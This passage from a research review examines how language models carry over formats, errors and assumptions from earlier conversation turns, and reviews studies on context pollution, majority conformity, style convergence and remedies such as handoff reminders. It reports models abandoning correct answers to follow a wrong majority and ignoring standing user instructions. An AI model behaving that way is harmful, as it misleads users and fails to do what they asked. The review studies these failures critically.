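In the main comparison by Huang and colleagues, four models continued conversations that users had originally held mostly with GPT-4 and other commercial models. This was a handoff, though the paper doesn't describe it that way. In another version, each model continued from its own replies. Two of the weaker models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, did better when their own earlier replies were removed, but somewhat better when the commercial models' replies were kept. This fits the gains weak models made in Khraishi and colleagues' handoff experiment, although the judge's instructions also differed between the two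 versions.

### Examples of context pollution

Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 look for pollution in GPT-5.2's replies. Haiku flagged 104 of 729 replies (14.3%), in 59 of 150 conversations. In the most common kind, with 39 cases, GPT-5.2 continued an earlier story, assumption or task structure instead of following the new instruction.

Their main example involves UMAP and t-SNE, two methods for plotting complex data on a flat map. A user asked GPT-5.2 for UMAP code, and the model chose a setting called the Jaccard distance. When the user later wrote "Use TSNE instead", the model kept the setting. It left the setting out when the earlier replies were removed.

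Huang and colleagues call the Jaccard distance setting a bug because they say it doesn't work with the t-SNE software, but that software, scikit-learn, does accept it. The setting clearly came from the earlier reply, but keeping it may have been sensible, since Jaccard distance suits the yes-or-no data in this conversation. A language model acting as judge may not be able to tell whether carrying something over is a mistake.

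Another example is closer to format anchoring. A user asked Qwen3-4B how to call one Python function inside another, and the model wrote a tutorial. The user then wrote, "Reflect on your response." The model wrote a second tutorial in much the same style instead of reflecting.

The researchers also tested whether any long text would have the same effect. They took the 96 flagged replies in the three most common categories, replaced all the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. Haiku found no pollution in any of the 96 new answers.

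This is weaker evidence than it looks. A model can't carry over faulty code that is no longer in the conversation, so the result is close to true by definition. The researchers also regenerated only the replies that Haiku had flagged, and some of those might have passed on a second attempt even with the original history.

In one of the new answers, GPT-5.2 described the unrelated text as a mistake but still treated it as its own, apologising that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies".

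Huang and colleagues finally trained a filter to decide, before each reply, whether the model should see the earlier ones. The filter predicts how likely the judge is to prefer an answer based on the full history, and subtracts a penalty for the length of that history:

*S* = *P*(full history is better) − *λ* × (length of earlier replies / average length)

The filter keeps the replies if *S* reaches a chosen threshold. For GPT-5.2, this preserved over 99% of the performance of always using the full history, while using 87% as many tokens. The filter wasn't very good at predicting the judge's preference, with an F1 score of 0.61 out of 1. It probably worked because keeping or dropping the replies often made little difference.

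### Yielding to a majority

"Conformity" usually means changing an answer to agree with a group, which is different from copying context. In a classic experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, people judged the length of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer, and some people gave that answer too.

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) adapted this for language models with 3,299 multiple-choice questions. Before the model answered, the prompt showed answers from six other participants. The researchers took the questions that the model had answered correctly alone and counted how many it now got wrong. When all six participants gave a wrong answer, five large models of that period got an average of 23.5% of these questions wrong. The average rose to 31.3% when the six had been right in earlier rounds.

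The highest figure, 47.2%, comes from trials in which the six participants had been wrong in earlier rounds but were right in the last one. Weng and colleagues count this as conformity too, but a model that answers wrongly after all six have answered correctly is departing from the majority, so the figure is better evidence of distrust.

Newer models conform too, but only to answers they treat as plausible. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six models from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini families. Each model filled the blank in ten sentences 100 times to measure how often it chose each word. For example, GPT-6 Luna most often described the destruction of the rainforest as "relentless". Each model then had to choose between words after seeing that other participants had all chosen one it had used less often.

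| The other participants' word | Average rise in how often the model chose it, with ten participants |
|---|---|
| One the model also used when alone | 49 points |
| One it never used, close in meaning to its favourite | 30 points |
| One it never used, partly similar in meaning | 24 points |
| One it never used, far in meaning | 0 points |

A single participant raised the first figure by 22 points, and going from five participants to ten made little difference. Several words fit each sentence, so a model that followed the group wasn't necessarily wrong. It may have treated the other answers as evidence about which word was best. This would agree with *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which found that models conform more when they are less certain of their own answer.

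### Matching a partner's style

People also adjust how they speak to match the person they are talking to, which linguists call convergence. The study that tested language models for this is the only one here that measured style directly, although the style to be matched was the other speaker's, not that of the model's own earlier turns.

In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had 16 Gemma and Llama models take over one speaker's part in dialogues from films, radio interviews and a collection of everyday conversations. They compared the models' lines with the original speaker's and with random lines from the same collection.

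For length, they scored the match between two turns as

1 − |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*)

where *a* and *b* are the lengths. A 30-word reply to a 10-word remark scores 0.5, and a reply of equal length scores 1. They also measured shared names, the use of common words such as pronouns and articles, and how many words in the reply were new.

The models usually matched the other speaker much more closely than random lines did, and often more closely than the human speaker had. They matched length significantly more closely than the humans did in 62.5% of comparisons, and reused significantly more of the other speaker's words in 79.2%. Models with chat training generally matched the other speaker less than those without it, except that they repeated more names.

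These results show that a model can pick up the length and wording of a conversation without being told to copy them, which makes it more plausible that length could carry over in a handoff. But the models were told to continue the conversation, which encourages them to match its style in a way that an ordinary request doesn't. The results also can't show that the models would have done better without the context, because there is no correct style for a line in a film.

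### Is all of this conformity?

"In-context conformity" is at best a loose label for all of these effects, because it suggests that the model is giving in to a group, and most of these experiments had no group. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou did use one, but even they say they are not claiming that a model feels social pressure.

A model can become more likely to repeat text in its prompt even if nobody in the conversation said it. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, put a sentence such as "Paris is part of France" before a question about which country Tokyo is in. They measured how likely each model was to give that sentence as its answer, with and without it in the prompt. Across 26 models, including the sentence made the models more likely to give it as their answer, even when it was false. The probability could still be very low, so this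 doesn't mean the models usually gave that answer.

Liu and Chu also traced the effect to 2–4% of the attention heads. Switching those heads off reduced the effect without making the models worse at the task. This looks like a copying mechanism that works without a group or an earlier assistant turn.

The effects also differ in how they change with model size and reasoning. Larger models showed less of the effect that Liu and Chu measured, and in the Qwen2 family, the larger model followed a wrong majority far less often (29% against 95%). But larger models were still prone to self-conditioning. Reasoning removed self-conditioning in Qwen3 but did not stop o3 and DeepSeek-R1 from getting lost in conversation. These contrasts suggest that the effects have more than one cause, but they don't establish it, because the studies used different models and tasks.

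Plausibility also seems to matter in different ways. Ten participants could not move a model towards a word with the wrong meaning, but many of the models Camassa and Shiller tested copied "EU" as the answer to questions unrelated to Europe. A group's answer may serve as evidence about the question, while a model's own earlier turns indicate what kind of reply comes next.

Format anchoring belongs with the effects that come from earlier assistant turns, as does conversational inertia, in which agents repeat their own past actions. Its closest relative is context pollution, which also covers style and ignored instructions:

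| Name | What carries over | Whose text | Does the model do better without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format anchoring | Tags, length, language, and whether replies keep the user's rules | Earlier assistant turns, by the same model or another | Sometimes, but good earlier replies may help |
| Context pollution | Code, false facts, style, or the structure of an earlier task | Earlier assistant turns | Sometimes, but many follow-up requests need part of the history |
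| Self-conditioning | A tendency to make errors | Earlier assistant turns | Yes, unless the model has learned to reason first |
| Pigeonholing | A particular answer, method or opinion | Earlier assistant turns or the user | Yes, if the answer is wrong |
| Lost in conversation | Early guesses and draft answers | The model's own earlier turns | Partly, in the maths test |
| Majority conformity | The group's answer | Other participants | Yes, if the group is wrong |
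| Linguistic convergence | Length and choice of words | The other speaker | There is no correct style to compare with |
| Contextual entrainment | A sentence from the prompt | Nobody in particular | Yes, if the sentence is irrelevant or false |

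## When should a model drop an inherited format, and what makes it do so?

A model should keep an inherited format when the user wants it, and drop it when it conflicts with an instruction that still applies. A user who liked a packing list formatted as a table expects the next list to be a table too. But if a user banned commas and the last two replies were full of them, the next reply should leave them out. The earlier replies can be equally consistent in both cases, so the model has to check what the user asked for instead of relying on their format alone.

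No study has tested a remedy for format anchoring after a handoff, so the evidence on remedies is indirect.

### What authority do earlier replies have?

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, settles conflicts by ranking instructions. Rules that nobody can override come first, followed by OpenAI's system messages, the developer's messages, the user's messages and default guidelines. Assistant messages come last, under the label "No Authority". The model should not let "its own previous messages" influence how it interprets higher-ranking principles.

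OpenAI announced a revision of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the ranking of authority "fundamentally unchanged", so a model's earlier replies presumably still have no authority.

According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, the revision also adds that a preference the model has inferred from context must never override an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank. The model also should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. Cornelißen points out that these rules describe intended behaviour, and that OpenAI says its current models don't fully follow them.

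The ranking applies only to OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises character and virtue more than rules of action.

### Applying the rules

Suppose a user sees the packing list and writes, "Great, now do one for Oslo in the same layout." Keeping the table is then a user instruction. If the user only asks for an Oslo list, the table is an inferred preference. The model can reasonably keep it, because context can override the default guidelines, but a request for "one sentence, please" takes priority. That request may apply only once, so the model could return to the table for the next city.

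In the cast-iron pan conversation, the ban on commas is an explicit instruction. Under the 2025 rules, only a later message of the same rank or an instruction of higher rank can override it. The two replies with commas are neither, and the user's later requests about length and the closing sentence don't conflict with the ban. When it is unclear whether an earlier message still applies, the model should lean towards assuming it does. The third reply should therefore have no commas.

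The trial in which Hermes answered in French is harder to judge, because the user had accepted 43 French replies after asking for Russian. Under OpenAI's rules, a model may set aside an instruction it suspects is a mistake, but when the user's intent is unclear, it should state its assumptions or ask. A good reply would have been in Russian and asked whether the user now preferred French.

The ranking also affects developers who write the earlier replies themselves to demonstrate a format. They want the model to copy those replies, but the replies are still assistant messages, so on a strict reading they have no authority. A line in the developer's message such as "Use the format of the earlier replies" would remove the doubt.

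### What to put in a handoff message

Besides a short handoff instruction, Khraishi and colleagues mention, but did not test, handoff summaries, small trained add-ons called adapters, and routing software that favours compatible pairs of models.

For the pan conversation, the message could be: "The user has asked for no commas, at most fifteen words, and the closing sentence 'Never use the dishwasher.' Earlier replies broke the first rule." This adds few tokens, but working out which rules still apply is difficult, and including a withdrawn rule would introduce a new error.

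The message's rank also matters, because OpenAI places developer messages above user messages. If a developer message contains the rule "Never use commas", the model would still obey it after the user lifted the ban. This is less likely if the message describes what the user has asked for, as the example does, instead of issuing the rule as the developer's own.

Two results from earlier sections are somewhat encouraging, though neither test involved a list of the user's rules. Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly better when told that another model had done the previous work, and five of six models were better at resisting a planted pattern after being warned about it.

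### A reminder with one example

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant test of a short inserted message. They collected 57 long sessions of people using the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, mostly for programming, and mainly studied persona drift. For example, a model asked about its favourite programming language in a new chat will often say it has no preferences, but after hours of debugging it may answer "Python".

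Ding and colleagues insert a short exchange to bring the model back to its usual behaviour. They call this remedy an "anchor", but I will call it the reminder, because "behavioural anchoring" here refers to the failure.

The conversation has four messages and about 78 tokens. The first message tells the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, and a scripted reply acknowledges this. The third asks for a one-line shell command to "list files in the current directory", with no introduction or markdown formatting, and the scripted reply is "ls".

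The researchers first tried the reminder on the format it demonstrates. They asked models for one shell command and nothing else, after either a real session or meaningless filler. Four Claude models followed the format less often after the real session, by 18 to 53 percentage points. The filler was as long as the session, so the length of the conversation can't explain the difference.

Models from other companies mostly kept to the format, though several wrote far longer replies than they did after the filler. These models were taking over a session that a Claude model had written, and there was no baseline in which each model wrote its own session.

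Models complied about 30% of the time when the reminder contained only the statement about being an assistant, and about 95% of the time when it contained only the example. But the example was itself a shell command, so it showed the models exactly what to do.

### Did it repair formats that it never showed?

Ding and colleagues ran a separate experiment to find out. Their first attempt failed because it was too easy: they emphasised each format three times in the prompt, and Claude Sonnet 5 got all 900 replies right. They then wrote nine harder tasks that stated the format only once and required an exact structure. In a pilot, they kept the tasks that the model passed between 30% and 90% of the time without help. Four remained:

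- a table in CSV format (values separated by commas), with an exact header and six rows
- three settings in YAML, a plain-text format for configuration files, in a fixed order and without quotation marks
- ten given words, reversed and in capitals, one per line
- a JSON object (a common format for exchanging data) with its keys in alphabetical order

They chose the ten Claude Code sessions and the ten Codex sessions with the most persona drift. They tested Sonnet 5 80% of the way through each session and again 100 assistant messages later. They used three versions of each conversation. One had nothing inserted, one had the reminder, and one had a placebo with the same four-message structure as the reminder. The placebo asked for bare unit conversions and gave "2000" as the answer to "convert two km to meters".

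With three attempts at each task, this came to

20 sessions × 2 points × 3 arms × 4 formats × 3 attempts = 1,440 replies

A program checked every reply. Each cell in this table gives the pass rate right after the insertion, followed by the rate 100 messages later.

| Format | Nothing inserted | Reminder | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSV | 77%, 87% | 92%, 78% | 92%, 83% |
| YAML | 75%, 47% | 93%, 78% | 98%, 52% |
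| Ten words | 93%, 100% | 97%, 100% | 98%, 95% |
| JSON | 83%, 95% | 98%, 85% | 100%, 97% |
| All four | 82%, 82% | 95%, 85% | 97%, 82% |

The reminder helped the model follow formats that the reminder had never shown, but not measurably more than the placebo did. Immediately after the insertion, the model failed 12 of 240 times with the reminder, 7 of 240 with the placebo and 43 of 240 with neither. Across both measurement points, the pass rates were 90.2% with the reminder, 89.4% with the placebo and 82.1% with neither. The difference between the reminder and the placebo was 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3.8 to +5.6.

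Even the 8.1-point gain over no insertion (interval 2.9 to 14.2) was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.073). The gain for YAML alone was 25 points and clearly significant.

Most of the reminder's benefit was gone 100 messages later. It still helped with YAML, but the model did worse on CSV and JSON with the reminder than without it. Each figure is based on only 60 replies, so the drops on CSV and JSON may be noise. A company that relied on such a reminder would probably have to repeat it.

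### Why would unit conversions help with YAML?

Without an insertion, nearly all of Sonnet 5's failures were correct answers inside a code fence, the markdown marks that set off a block of code. Both inserted exchanges end with only the answer, without a fence. The model may have copied that format. If so, the insertion works through the same tendency that caused the failures, by giving the model a better recent reply to imitate.

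Ding and colleagues conclude that any fresh, tidy exchange of this kind will restore the format. But their experiment can't separate the effect of freshness from that of tidiness, because both inserted exchanges were tidy. Adding a fresh but untidy exchange, with its answer inside a code fence, would show whether the interruption alone helps.

The experiment also had no arm with a new conversation or with filler. Sonnet 5 might put YAML in a code fence whatever came before, so the results don't establish that the earlier replies caused the failures. Ding and colleagues describe the failures as a result of drift, which is a stronger claim than this comparison supports. The comparison also covers only one model.

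The content of the reminder mattered more for persona. On a scale from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like), Sonnet 5 averaged 1.54 with nothing inserted, 2.00 with the unit conversions and 2.91 with the reminder. Stating the reminder's instructions before the session and again just before the question, without an example, scored slightly higher, at 2.99. The effect of repeating the user's original goal for the session faded towards zero.

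This suggests that a handoff message should name the behaviour it is meant to change. It should probably also come late in the conversation. In four Claude models, the reminder worked better as a recent exchange than a similar statement did in the system message. Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 3.00 with the recent exchange and 2.57 with the system message. The system message lacked the example, so position may not be the only reason for the difference. There are no results on how the repeated instructions or the change of position affect formats.

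### Other remedies and their costs

The main alternatives have some support from the studies in earlier sections:

| Remedy | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restate every rule just before the reply | Compliance rose by 22 points (Epstein and colleagues) | Software has to work out which rules still apply |
| Replace earlier replies with summaries | Answers were about as good as with the full text for three of four models (Huang and colleagues) | A summary can pass on a mistake or omit a detail |
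| Clear old rounds | Agents scored 6 to 15 points higher than with the full history (Wan and colleagues) | The model loses facts it may need |
| Reason before answering | Hermes obeyed 60% of the time, up from 4%, on full tasks (Camassa and Shiller) | Replies are slower and use more tokens |
| Train on planted mistakes | Accuracy after the assistant's mistakes rose by roughly 15 points (Nam and colleagues) | The model may learn to avoid good replies too |

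Restating the rules is the safest of these to try first, because it leaves the history in place. If that isn't enough, the next step is to shorten or remove earlier replies, which is riskier.

Ding and colleagues estimated what a model loses when its history is removed. They took 25 points in a session where the agent was about to use a tool, such as one that opens a file. They gave three models either the roughly 3,000 tokens before each point or an equally long extract from an unrelated session. They then scored how closely the details of each model's next tool call matched those of the original agent's.

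With the right history, the score was 0.15 higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.19 higher for Mistral Small and 0.22 higher for Kimi K2.6. These figures exclude cases where a model failed to produce a usable call. If those cases are counted as zero, the advantage falls to between 0.07 and 0.14, and only Kimi's remains significant. For Sonnet, nearly all the benefit came when the next step was the same type of task as the work just before it, though there were too few cases to test that difference properly.

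Removing earlier turns can also delete a format the user wants. If the user asks about Oslo "in the same layout" and the software has removed the previous list, the model has no layout to follow. A summary of the removed turns would have to record the format the user liked, such as a three-column table, as well as the content.

Summarising a session also does not reliably reset a model's behaviour. Coding agents summarise automatically when a session gets too long, and Ding and colleagues found that average persona drift changed by only 0.03 on the same 0-to-3 scale across 169 such events. In the session they examined most closely, they took the later measurement 100 steps after the summary. Some models had drifted within 25 steps of the start, so a model could have recovered briefly after the summary and drifted again before that measurement. They did not test whether formatting survives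 a summary in the same way.

Some handoffs don't need fixing. In the programming conversations in *The Handoff Tax*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95% of the tasks alone and 94% to 96% when it took over from Luna early, midway or late with the full history. The late switch also cost less than half as much as using Sol throughout. Opus did much worse after a late switch in the same kind of conversation, so a company should test its own pair of models before removing any of the history.

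### When the model has to do the work

Reasoning and training are meant to help the model handle the conversation better without changing the conversation itself. Reasoning is easier to try because many models have a setting for it. But it did not stop o3 and DeepSeek-R1 from getting lost when instructions arrived in pieces, and Ding and colleagues found strong persona drift in models with and without reasoning.

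Training could make a separate remedy unnecessary, but users can't count on every new model being better. When Ding and colleagues tested three newer models in September 2026, Claude Opus 5's persona score was 1.20 points lower after a real session than after filler. The drop was 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6. The size of these scores depends on which model acts as judge, and nobody has shown that the models would rank the same way on formatting.

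Training a model only against bad examples could also teach it to drop the packing-list table that its user liked. The training conversations would need to include formats the user approved as well as broken rules, and the reward would need to depend on what the user had asked for.
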